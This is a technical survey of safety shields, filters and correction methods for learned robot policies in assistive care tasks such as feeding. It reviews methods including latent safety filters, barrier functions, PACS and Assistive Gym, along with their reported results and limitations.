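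Yin and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they wanted the robot hand to let go of an object. Most of their data showed the hand holding objects firmly, so it was hard to prompt the model to release them. They therefore switched the controller off whenever the hand had to let go. A feeding arm would need a similar bypass, which would also let harmful commands through.

Sun and colleagues point out that a model trained on very uniform expert movements may reject safe but unconventional ones. More varied demonstrations would help, but they also make it harder to tell essential expert movements from harmless exploration.

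Like a frozen decoder, the diffusion model gives unreliable output in unfamiliar states, for example if the person slumps in the chair. According to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), methods that correct single actions may struggle with tasks or behaviours outside their training data. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* warns that there are almost no guarantees against unexpected failures once such a policy is in use.

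Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may visit different states from the experts, but they did not find this a critical problem in their tests. They suggest that corrected actions tend to bring the robot back to familiar states. This might work for a drifting spacecraft, but a correction to the arm can't return the person to their usual position.

### Faster and steadier corrections

Sun and colleagues replaced the repeated denoising with a *consistency model*, a network trained to produce the fully denoised result in one step. Their method treats the pilot's action as though it were already noisy and denoises it without adding noise first. In Lunar Lander this took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per action, compared with 10 to 19 for partial diffusion. Both are fast enough for a feeding arm that takes ten actions per second.

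Removing the random noise may matter more than speed. In the straw example, the noise-free path from 0.2 always leads to $+1$, so the arm keeps to the side it was already on. The formula Sun and colleagues derive for the best denoiser is a weighted average of the demonstrations, so it does not guarantee the nearest demonstration, as they argue it does. In this example the average equals $\tanh(0.2/\sigma^2)$, which is 0.95 for $\sigma = 1/3$, close to the safe path, but 0.197 for $\sigma = 1$, which is still a collision. An ideal consistency model would follow the whole path to $+1$. A real network would still turn some proposals near 0 into collisions, as the CVAE decoder does.

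With a noisy pilot, the one-step method raised success in a simulated peg-insertion task from 24% to 72%, while partial diffusion reached 28%. In a charger-plug task with half a millimetre of clearance, pilots succeeded 17% to 32% of the time by themselves but never with partial diffusion, even though Sun and colleagues tried ten noise schedules. However, with a Lunar Lander pilot whose actions were too weak, the lander crashed in 11% of episodes under the one-step method, compared with 3% under partial diffusion.

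In a trial with ten people and a real robot arm, a version of the method raised successful peg insertions from 40 to 50 out of 60. Emergency stops for excessive contact force and timeouts both counted as failures, and the published success rates do not separate them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, also found partial noising hard to tune. Their method starts from a rough movement suggested by a person or a vision-language model. It runs a generative policy backwards to find the noise that corresponds to the movement, then runs the policy forwards again. Among 42 simulated tasks on which the original policy almost always failed, their method raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11, while partial noising did so on four.

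With infinitely small steps, the reversal would return exactly the movement it started from, even if that movement caused a collision. The correction comes from the numerical error of taking only ten steps. This seems useful for turning rough directions into precise movements, but it gives a designer no clear way to set how strongly the method corrects dangerous movements.

Partial diffusion has another weakness when the command leaves out some of the action's dimensions. A joystick may control only an arm's position, for example, while the model's actions also include the wrist and gripper. *Assistron* (2026) reports that filling in the missing dimensions with random noise produced erratic movements, because the noise broke the learned relationship between the dimensions. Guiding the model towards the command throughout denoising gave much smoother assistance.

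### Choosing when and how strongly to correct

A fixed noise level applies the same correction to good and bad actions, which can make a skilled pilot perform much worse. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a task where a simulated arm had to touch targets at random positions. An expert pilot reached 18.8 targets per minute alone and none with constant partial diffusion at $\gamma = 0.2$. McMahan and colleagues suggest that the diffusion copilot could not infer the exact target from the pilot's actions.

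Their method, IDA, uses the same kind of copilot but replaces the pilot's action only when a critic rates the copilot's action higher for every possible goal. The expert then reached 18.8 targets per minute again, and a noisy pilot improved from 1.6 to 3.3. Eight people also tried both methods in Lunar Lander:

| | Success | Crashes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Constant correction | 68% | 3.6% | 14% |
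| IDA | 92% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

IDA completed the task much more often, but constant correction had fewer than half as many crashes. If a timeout only delays a meal and a crash can injure someone, constant correction might be the better choice. IDA also depends on a critic taken from an expert trained in simulation for up to 3 million steps.

IDA switches the correction on or off but does not vary its strength. Sun and colleagues describe a system that would correct clumsy actions strongly and skilled ones lightly, but leave it to future work. They made the choice of strength less critical by also giving the model a prediction of where the pilot's action would lead. With this prediction, success stayed level when they set the strength above its best value, although this variant can do worse when the pilot's actions are very erratic.

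*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) suggests a way to set the noise from data. It partially noises an expert's action and denoises it with a learned policy, which produces actions between the expert's and the policy's. It then uses the policy's noise schedule to estimate how large the policy's errors are. A designer could use a similar estimate to choose $\gamma$ for a particular policy, but would need expert actions for comparison.

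### Tests on learned policies

Yin and colleagues tested DexGen on a policy controlling a simulated robot hand. They added heavy noise to the policy's commands, so the errors were artificial, as they were for the delayed and noisy spacecraft pilots. With DexGen correcting the commands, the hand held objects 10 to 100 times longer.

*DexFLEX* (Wan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) corrects a policy's own errors. Its controller partially noises the finger movement the policy proposes, then denoises it. It also generates movements without using the proposal. The controller predicts how each candidate would change the fingers' contact with the object and uses a learned score to choose which one to carry out. An image-based policy with this controller succeeded in 46.7% of trials, compared with about 30% for correction without contact prediction and 13% when the policy predicted joint movements directly.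 The policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, not from reward, so it had no reward to exploit.

Wan and colleagues also tested plausibility as the only safeguard. Two finger movements can be equally plausible and equally close to the command even though only one keeps a supporting finger in place. In simulation with faulty commands, the full controller scored 0.86 on a measure of how long each attempt lasted. A version that chose the candidate closest to the command scored 0.52, although its candidates came from the same generative model.

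## Shields that predict where an action leads before allowing it

Like DexFLEX, a shield predicts what an action will do, but it uses the prediction to prevent harm. Just before the robot moves, the shield goes through four steps:

1. It receives the action that a policy, or a person with a joystick, proposes.
2. It predicts the state that would follow.
3. It checks whether a safe continuation exists from that state.
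4. If one exists, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the robot carries out a *fallback* action, such as braking.

In the earlier example of a spoon two centimetres from someone's lips, the shield would allow an action that leads to a speed of 10 cm/s, from which the arm can still stop in time. If the action would lead to 20 cm/s, the arm would brake instead.

If the robot starts in a state with a safe continuation and every prediction is correct, it will always have a safe continuation, because the shield allows only actions that lead to another such state. When the shield refuses an action, the robot can follow the continuation checked one step earlier. This holds for any policy, so a designer can shield an existing policy without retraining it. The guarantee depends on the predictions, which some shields make with a model learned from recordings and others calculate from known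 equations of motion.

### Latent safety filters

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) tried to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. The motion of a soft bag and its contents is very hard to describe with equations, so they trained a world model on camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state $z$, and a second network predicts the next latent state $z'$ from the current one and an action. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to compute a margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

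By the time a spill is visible, it is too late to prevent it. The filter therefore learns a value that looks ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(z')\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This value is the smallest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. It matches the feasibility value in FISOR with the sign reversed, so positive means safe. FISOR's critic learns only from recorded actions, but this value can account for any action the world model can simulate. The same calculation produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value and needs no demonstrations of recovery. In one simulated example, the value became negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, but the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

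At run time, the robot carries out the proposed action if $V(z')$ is above a small threshold (0.3 on the real arm) and follows the fallback policy otherwise.

For the real arm, the world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spilling. Training the filter then took no more environment steps. A care robot would need its own equivalent of the 150 spills, which could mean recordings of people being hurt. In the simulated tests with blocks, the world model was trained alongside a policy still learning by trial and error, so that version needed steps in the simulator.

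Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a diffusion policy trained on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. They had secretly sealed the opening so that nothing could fall out during the demonstrations, but the same movement spills an open bag. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled in four, and in three of those it dropped a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a second policy, trained on good demonstrations, which spilled one sweet in 15 trials with or without it.

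In the simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Failures fell from 36% without the filter to 20% with it, but with 50 trials in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed on two varieties of another brand of sweets, whose bags were stiffer. With one, the filter intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder encoded the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model had never learned how the new bags move. A feeding robot could have the same problem with a new person, who may look much like the people in the recordings but move differently.

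### When the world model does not know

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious or too confident. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a crash. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes the opposite error. The recordings never showed the simulated car entering one of the two forbidden areas. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place, so the filter rated the drive as safe.

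Their method, UNISafe, treats predictions that the world model can't support as failures. Several networks each predict the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution, and the uncertainty is

$$u = H(\text{pooled prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{single prediction}),$$

where $H$ is an entropy, a measure of spread. The subtraction separates ignorance from ordinary randomness. If every network predicts the same chance that a person will cough, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If the person wears an oxygen mask for the first time and the networks predict different outcomes, $u$ is large. UNISafe then replaces the margin with

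$$\min\{\ell(z),\ k(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. A state counts as a failure if it looks like one or if the uncertainty exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The value function looks ahead to both kinds of failure, so the fallback policy also learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses recordings held back from training. They score each recording by the level of uncertainty that only a small, chosen fraction of its steps exceed. With 99 recordings and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new recording from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold.

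The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not missed dangers. It would hold even if the threshold were too high for any prediction to exceed. On the car task, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

The researchers also tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The filters learned from 3,000 recorded trajectories of the arm's policy, which had been trained online. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

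| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but it overrode more than five times as many actions. The version that did not distinguish lack of knowledge from randomness had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but left over a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, where the recordings included 90 failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the original filter.

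### Barrier functions learned from people

The filter trained only on successes treats every unfamiliar state as a possible failure. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) applies this approach to robots that work from images. It trains an encoder, a dynamics model and a *barrier function*, and changes the policy's action as little as possible to keep the robot in familiar states. Tests on simulated navigation and driving were promising, but the method doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay in familiar states. In Seo and colleagues' tests, the success-only filter had a 28% failure rate, compared with 20% for UNISafe, which suggests that data on successes alone is not enough for more complex tasks.

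A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary:

$$\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha\bigl(h(s)\bigr) \ge 0 ,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Suppose that $h$ is the distance in centimetres between a robot's gripper and a person's hand, and that $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second. The gripper may then approach at up to 20 cm/s from ten centimetres away, but only at 4 cm/s from two centimetres.

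*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents *SECURE*, a method in which the person who will work beside the robot defines the barrier. The robot stays still while the person moves an arm around it and shows which positions feel too close. These "near-dangerous" states surround the harmful ones, so avoiding them keeps the robot out of the harmful states without anyone having to demonstrate an injury.

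The shield draws a batch of actions from the policy, discards those that violate the barrier condition, and averages the rest. The average of two safe movements can cause a collision, as in the drinking straw example, so SECURE also checks the average. If the average is unsafe, SECURE chooses the safe action closest to it. If too few of the sampled actions are safe, it widens the search in the directions that look dangerous.

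Learning the barrier takes no trial and error. However, the main experiments used a policy trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that runs the policy in the environment and adjusts it until its behaviour is hard to tell apart from the demonstrations. The shield must also be able to predict how each action will change the state.

Adding the shield to this policy had the following effects:

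| Task | Success without shield | Success with shield | Dangerous without shield | Dangerous with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 moving cars | 47% | 49% | 75% | 4% |
| Simulated arm pushing a tall block | 53% | 97% | 31% | 0% |
| Real arm cutting food near a person's arm | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The last row covers only ten trials per policy, so a policy that made no contact could still have a contact rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

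Yang and colleagues also report that SECURE performs well when up to half of the safety labels are wrong. This is hard to believe if the errors were random, because randomly flipping half of the labels in a balanced dataset leaves no information about which states are safe.

Twelve people then taught a real arm to place a cup of coffee beside them, and gave it average safety ratings of 31 to 35 out of 42. They gave the highest ratings to a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations with a barrier trained on the person's own. The study was too small to show that this combination is better, but the participants' comments suggest why it might be. With a barrier trained on everyone's data, one participant found the robot overly cautious and another felt it was aiming the cup at their face.

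### TAIL-Safe: practising failure in a reconstructed room

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, collect examples of failure in simulation. They take 100 photographs of the robot's workspace and build a three-dimensional copy of it in about 20 minutes. An imitation-learning policy then attempts the task about 500 times in the copy, while the researchers move objects by up to five centimetres, rotate them by up to 30 degrees and disturb the robot's actions. About 40% of the attempts fail. The method avoids failures on a real robot but needs new simulated steps.

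Each step receives a score $h(s,a)$ based on whether the robot can see the object, recognise it and grasp it from its current position. A critic then learns the lowest score still to come:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\bigl\{h(s,a),\ \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s'))\bigr\}.$$

The latent filter's value is based on the robot acting as safely as it can. The score from TAIL-Safe's critic is instead based on the policy $\pi$ continuing as usual, so a negative score means that $\pi$ is likely to fail, although another policy might still succeed. TAIL-Safe scores the proposed action directly, without first predicting the next state. If the score is negative, it adjusts the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest.

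On a real robot arm, the policy alone succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts at two tasks with disturbed objects. With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each task. The published figures are inconsistent, because 25% of 50 attempts is not a whole number, but the improvement is far larger than any rounding error. As in Tytarenko's experiments, these rates measure task success, not harm.

The critic missed 0.84% of unsafe states in held-out simulated data, but the simulated copy had predicted success in 8% of real grasp failures. The copy reproduces the robot's movements and the look of the room, but not contact forces.

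It is also unclear how early the warnings come, because the paper gives an average of 410 milliseconds before failure and the project page by Ahmed and Begum gives about 23 milliseconds. An arm moving a spoon at 10 cm/s and braking at 0.5 m/s² needs 200 milliseconds to stop, so only the longer warning would leave enough time.

Ahmed and Begum also tested whether disagreement among five separately trained policies could predict failure. It predicted failure barely better than chance, because the policies tended to choose the same wrong action. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar situations, as it does in UNISafe, but it may miss errors in familiar ones.

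### Braking along the planned path

When the equations of motion are known, a shield can check an action without learning anything. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) places such a shield around diffusion policies. Its method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), changes the robot arm's speed but not its path.

PACS turns the diffusion policy's short sequence of actions into a smooth path through all the planned positions. Up to a thousand times a second, the shield checks a plan to move a little further along this path and then brake to a stop on it. It calculates every position that the arm and any nearby person could reach in that time, given limits on the person's speed and on measurement errors. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm continues along the path. If they do, it follows the last stopping motion that passed the check. In tasks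 that allow gentle contact, the arm may also continue if its energy on impact would stay below a limit for the part of the body it could hit.

The regions grow quickly. If a person's hand can move at 2 m/s and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand could travel 40 centimetres before the arm stops. A shield that forbids all contact must start braking the arm while the hand is still that far from the arm's stopping path.

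Many other shields steer the arm around the person instead. This takes the arm to positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, where the diffusion policy's actions are unreliable. Braking changes only when the arm reaches each position, so the arm stays at positions covered by the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues also leave speed out of the policy's inputs, so that a slow or stationary arm does not give the policy unfamiliar inputs either.

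PACS was compared with a shield that uses a barrier function to steer the arm away from moving objects. On three simulated tasks, the average success rate was 70% without a shield, 69% with PACS when it forbade all contact, and 4% with the barrier function. A real arm then sorted blocks while a person reached for other blocks on the same table. PACS succeeded in 80% of 30 trials and the barrier function in 43%. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly 14 to 59 percentage points, so PACS has a clear advantage of uncertain size. The arm's recorded paths show that the barrier function often pushed it outside the region covered by the demonstrations, which would help explain its lower success rate.

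Braking explains only part of the benefit. A version of PACS that planned a separate path for each action, instead of one for the whole sequence, averaged only 41% in simulation. The 70% baseline also already reflects a drawback of PACS, which controls the arm through its joint angles. A standard controller that moved the gripper directly succeeded 91% of the time without a shield.

PACS needs no training data or environment steps for learning, although the policies on the real arm learned from 50 demonstrations per task. In a feeding test with a printed face, the arm succeeded in 63% of trials with or without the shield. It broke the safety limit at 85% of time steps without the shield and at none with it. The researchers also demonstrated feeding with a real person but did not report success rates for this test.

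### Checking every candidate inside a diffusion planner

PACS checks a diffusion model's output once it is complete, while *Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) puts the check inside the denoising process. Its planner does not learn from recorded data. At each of 100 denoising steps, it makes 20,000 random variations of the current plan, calculates the outcome of each from the equations of motion, and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost.

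The shield follows each variation one time step at a time. After each step, it simulates a backup controller that tries to stop the vehicle. If the vehicle can stop without a collision, the shield accepts the step. If not, the backup controller takes over for the rest of the plan. All the variations are therefore safe before the planner averages them. Averaging can make a plan unsafe again, for the same reason as in SECURE, so the final plan also goes through the shield.

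Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated vehicles parking among 36 obstacles, with 100 trials per vehicle. A lorry with a trailer is hard to reverse because the trailer can swing round and fold against the cab.

| Safety method | Lorry: success | Lorry: violations | Lorry with limited acceleration: success | Lorry with limited acceleration: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for unsafe plans | 64% | 36% | 81% | 19% |
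| Nudging plans away from danger | 51% | 43% | 80% | 20% |
| Shield | 100% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

The shielded planner took between 0.3 and 1.6 seconds per plan. Another method, which moved each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, averaged 33 minutes for a simple car with only six obstacles and exceeded the one-hour limit for both lorries.

The planner needs no demonstrations, but it has no model of how people normally behave. A feeding robot that used it would take any collision-free path with a low cost, including one that frightens the person, unless the designer made the cost function penalize such paths. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the planner on a physical vehicle.

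### Training with the shield in place

A shield changes the actions that reach the robot, so the policy can end up in states it did not encounter in training. PACS reduces this problem by keeping the robot on the planned path. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) instead trains the policy with its shield in place.

Their method, FAGIL, divides the possible actions into a grid of boxes. For each box, it checks whether a fallback such as an emergency brake would remain safe even if every other road user behaved in the worst possible way. The policy, a Gaussian or a normalising flow, proposes an action. If the action is in an unsafe box, the *safety layer* moves it to the corresponding place in the nearest safe box. Several proposals can now lead to the same final action $a$, so its probability density is a sum over all of them:

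$$p(a) = \sum_k \bigl|\det J_k^{-1}(a)\bigr|\; p_{\text{policy}}\bigl(g_k^{-1}(a)\bigr).$$

Here $g_k$ is the function that moves box $k$, $g_k^{-1}$ maps an action back to its original proposal, and $J_k^{-1}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g_k^{-1}$. The formula gives exact gradients, so the policy can learn through the layer.

FAGIL can show that a whole box of actions is safe by testing only the action at its centre, using a bound on how quickly the safety margin can change between actions. If the central action has a safety margin of $m$, and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, every action within $m/L$ of the centre is safe. Geiger and Straehle prove a value for $L$ that contains the factor $\beta^T$, where $\beta$ limits how much a small difference in motion can grow in one step and $T$ is the number of steps ahead. With $\beta = 1.1$ and 50 steps, this factor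 is about 117, so the boxes may have to be very small. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of controls. Ten divisions per dimension give 100 boxes for a car with two controls and ten million for an arm with seven joints.

In theory, training with the layer can matter a great deal. Geiger and Straehle consider a trained policy that differs from the demonstrator by a small amount $\varepsilon$. They prove that its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most proportional to $\varepsilon T$ if the layer was present in training, but can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$ if the designer adds it only afterwards. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, $\varepsilon T$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 40. In their worst-case example, the layer diverts a car onto the hard shoulder to avoid a crash, and the car stays there for the rest of the drive because the policy's training never included the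 hard shoulder.

The measured difference between training with the layer and adding it afterwards was much smaller. On recordings of real motorway traffic, both shielded policies had no collisions, while the same imitation method without a shield crashed or left the road in 11% to 13% of drives. Penalising crashes during training did no better, at 11% to 22%. The policies trained with the layer ended up a quarter to a third further from the human driver's path than the unshielded ones, and adding the layer afterwards was only slightly worse. Training required simulated driving, in which the policy controlled one car while the others replayed their recorded movements.

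### What the guarantees cover

A calculated guarantee holds only under its assumptions. For PACS, the sensors must locate the person within a stated error, the person must not move faster than the assumed limit, and the arm must follow its path closely. If a blanket hides the person's hand from the camera, the proof does not cover the hand. Kim and colleagues assume that nothing goes wrong in the quarter of a second between checks, during which a vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels half a metre. Geiger and Straehle ignore cars behind the controlled car, because otherwise most starting positions could count as unsafe.

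The guarantee also covers only the harm the designer specified. PACS treats a stationary arm as safe, so its constraint is still met if a person leans forward onto a still spoon. It also can't detect that the soup is too hot or that the person hasn't swallowed the last mouthful.

Learned shields can cover harms that are hard to express in equations, such as spills, but they offer at most statistical evidence of safety. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal assurance because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors. UNISafe's calibration applies only to its detection of unfamiliar predictions. TAIL-Safe succeeded in all 50 trials of each task, but at 95% confidence its failure rate on a task could still be as high as 5.8%, and even that bound holds only if future disturbances resemble the tested ones.

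The latent filters also average over chance events. If the best available action leads to a value of +1 when the person keeps still, which happens 90% of the time, and −1 when the person coughs, the average is 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the filter classifies the state as safe despite a 10% chance of harm. Nakamura and colleagues suggest using the worst of several predicted outcomes instead of the average, which would make the filter more cautious. PACS already plans for every movement within the person's assumed limits.

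### False alarms and missing fallbacks

Because danger is rare, even an accurate shield can produce mostly false alarms. TAIL-Safe flagged 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. If one step in a thousand were dangerous, a shield with TAIL-Safe's error rates would catch about ten dangerous actions in 10,000 steps and stop about 158 safe ones, so about 94% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

Making a shield stricter can prevent only a few more violations while leaving many more tasks unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with one that estimates the probability of a future violation and blocks any action above a set risk limit. Lowering the comparison filter's limit from 10% to 5% reduced violations from 28% to 22% of trials but raised unfinished tasks from 4% to 70%. People who depend on the robot for food might switch off a shield that interrupts meals this often.

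A shield also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action. FAGIL keeps the last fallback manoeuvre that passed its check and uses it if no box is entirely safe. This works only if the car had a safe action at the start, and the experiments excluded drives that began in unsafe states. TAIL-Safe stops searching after ten corrections, even if it has not found a safe action. The latent filters always return an action, but in a state with a negative value they predict that even their best action leads to a failure.

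For a parked lorry, stopping is a safe fallback, but it isn't if a person starts to choke with a feeding robot's spoon in their mouth. PACS can only slow down or stop on the path the policy has planned, so it can't pull the spoon out unless the policy has already planned that. The robot would need a retreat as a second fallback, and the shield would have to check at every step that the way out of the mouth was still clear. A latent filter could in principle learn such a retreat by itself, but only if its world model had been trained on enough retreats to predict where they lead.

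## What has been shown in assistive and care robotics

A robot that feeds, washes or dresses someone has to touch them, so its designer can't simply forbid contact, although a shield can often protect people from other robots that way. Zhang and colleagues also point out that commanding an arm to a position inside a stiff surface produces a large force. A spoon that travels five millimetres too far may hurt someone when it hits a tooth, even though the same error in the air would be harmless.

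Force readings alone do not show whether a contact is comfortable. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021) rejects applied force as a measure of comfort in feeding because each bite jolts the fork, often harder than the small contacts that make a transfer uncomfortable. A force limit low enough to catch those contacts would also interrupt the meal during ordinary bites.

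Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* that people with mobility impairments often struggle to hold an arm in a convenient position for long. Some also can't pull away or push the robot back, so a harmful contact may last until the robot ends it.

Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodiment Meets Environment* that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in robot datasets, and that collecting data during constant contact is risky. For comparison, the general-purpose robot model RT-1 needed about 130,000 demonstrations gathered over 17 months. Zhang and colleagues add that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are also scarce.

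### Assistive Gym and its measure of success

Using simulated people avoids these risks. Erickson and colleagues' simulator, Assistive Gym, covers six tasks: scratching an itch, bathing, drinking, feeding, dressing and moving a person's arm. Each simulated person has 40 movable joints and one randomly chosen impairment. Tremor shifts the joints by up to 20 degrees, weakness can reduce their strength to a quarter of normal, and stiffness can halve their range of motion.

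The reward includes penalties that stand in for the person's preferences. Each task uses only the penalties that apply to it.

| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1 |
| Fast movement of the robot's gripper | 0.25 |
| More than 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Force away from the target | 0.01 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
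| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

If the simulator measures force in newtons and spills in particles of food, pressing on someone's cheek with 10 newtons for one second incurs the same penalty as dropping one particle. A policy that maximises this reward could sometimes press on the person's face to avoid a spill.

The success score leaves out even these penalties. In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), scratching succeeds after 25 scratching motions near the itch, and bathing succeeds once the robot has wiped off 30% of the markers on the arm. A robot can therefore succeed even if it scratches hard enough to break the skin. *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) uses the same simulator but reports results better, listing penalties for spills, force in the wrong place and excessive force next to the success rate.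 Its robot receives only the task reward and has to infer the person's preferences from their behavior.

Success also depends heavily on how much the simulated person helps. Erickson and colleagues trained some simulated people together with the robot to earn the same reward. When these people replaced ones who held still, the best robot's success rate rose from 26% to 89% in dressing, from 24% to 81% in bathing and from 88% to 99% in feeding. The trained people are unusually helpful, because each has practised with the robot that assists them.

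### Real people in virtual reality

Erickson, Gu and Kemp had eight able-bodied volunteers, aged 19 to 24, take the place of the simulated person. The volunteers wore a virtual reality headset, and their head and hand movements controlled the simulated body. The robot was also virtual, so it could not hurt them. The table shows success rates for the Jaco arm, which Tytarenko later used.

| Task | Simulated people | Volunteers | Volunteers, revised policy |
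|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The average fell from 46% to 16%. In one failure, the arm moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch. On average, a second robot, the PR2, did about as well with volunteers as in simulation, although it never succeeded at bathing them.

The researchers traced the failures mainly to two details of the simulated people, who all had the same height for their sex and never bent at the waist. For the revised policies, they varied the torso's height by up to 20 centimetres and the waist's starting angles by up to 10 degrees either way. The figures for individual tasks are rough because there were only eight volunteers, but the volunteers also rated the revised policies as significantly more successful, comfortable and safe.

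The original and revised policies earned similar rewards and success rates in simulation, so a designer who tested only in simulation could not have told which policy would work with people. Any generative model that copies such a policy's successful episodes has the same problem, because all of those episodes involved a simulated person.

### Searching for the movements that break a policy

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, searched for such failures automatically. They first trained a robot to scratch one simulated person's itch, with a success rate of nearly 100%. They then froze the robot's policy $\pi_R$ and trained new policies for the person, $\pi_H'$, to maximise

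$$-R(\pi_R, \pi_H') - \lambda\, D(\pi_H' \,\|\, \pi_H),$$

where $R$ is the robot's expected reward and $\pi_H$ is the original person. This resembles the KL-penalised objective for a robot policy, except that the learner controls the person and tries to make the robot fail. The divergence $D$ keeps the person's movements natural. A discriminator, a network that learns to tell the new movements from 40 recorded episodes of the original person, provides the estimate of $D$.

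With $\lambda = 0$, the person does whatever ruins the robot's performance, while a large $\lambda$ keeps them close to their original behavior. RIGID trains 54 policies for the person with different values of $\lambda$ and plots how badly the robot does at each level of naturalness. The outer edge of the points is the *natural-adversarial frontier*, and a smaller area under it means a more robust robot.

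Many failures occurred at naturalness scores of 0.4 to 0.8, where the discriminator still took much of the movement for the original person's. He and colleagues then compared four ways of training the robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success with natural movements |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| Three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| Learned representation of varied people (PALM) | 0.668 | 95% |
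| One person plus failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper's text states that both existing robustness methods improve on the first policy, but PALM's area is larger than the first policy's, which is worse. The last policy scores best, partly because RIGID supplied both its training examples and its test. A different search might find other weaknesses.

He et al. also tested two of the policies in virtual reality with eight new users and one author, who tried to make the robot fail. RIGID found movements that were as natural as theirs but more damaging. The author reported that one policy was easy to break by extending an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable rotation.

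In this study, "natural" means similar to one simulated person. A discriminator trained on steady movements would rate a muscle spasm as unnatural, so a search with a high $\lambda$ would avoid spasms, even though they may be ordinary for the person in the chair. The discriminator also scores each moment separately, so it is poorly suited to finding failures that depend on timing.

### What a model trained on one kind of person can miss

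A generative model of robot actions has the same limitation, and filtering for success can make it worse. Suppose feeding succeeds in 60% of 1,000 recorded meals with people who can lean towards the spoon, and in 10% of 1,000 meals with people who can't. The filter keeps 600 meals from the first group and 100 from the second, so people who can't lean forward make up half of the attempts but only a seventh of the training data.

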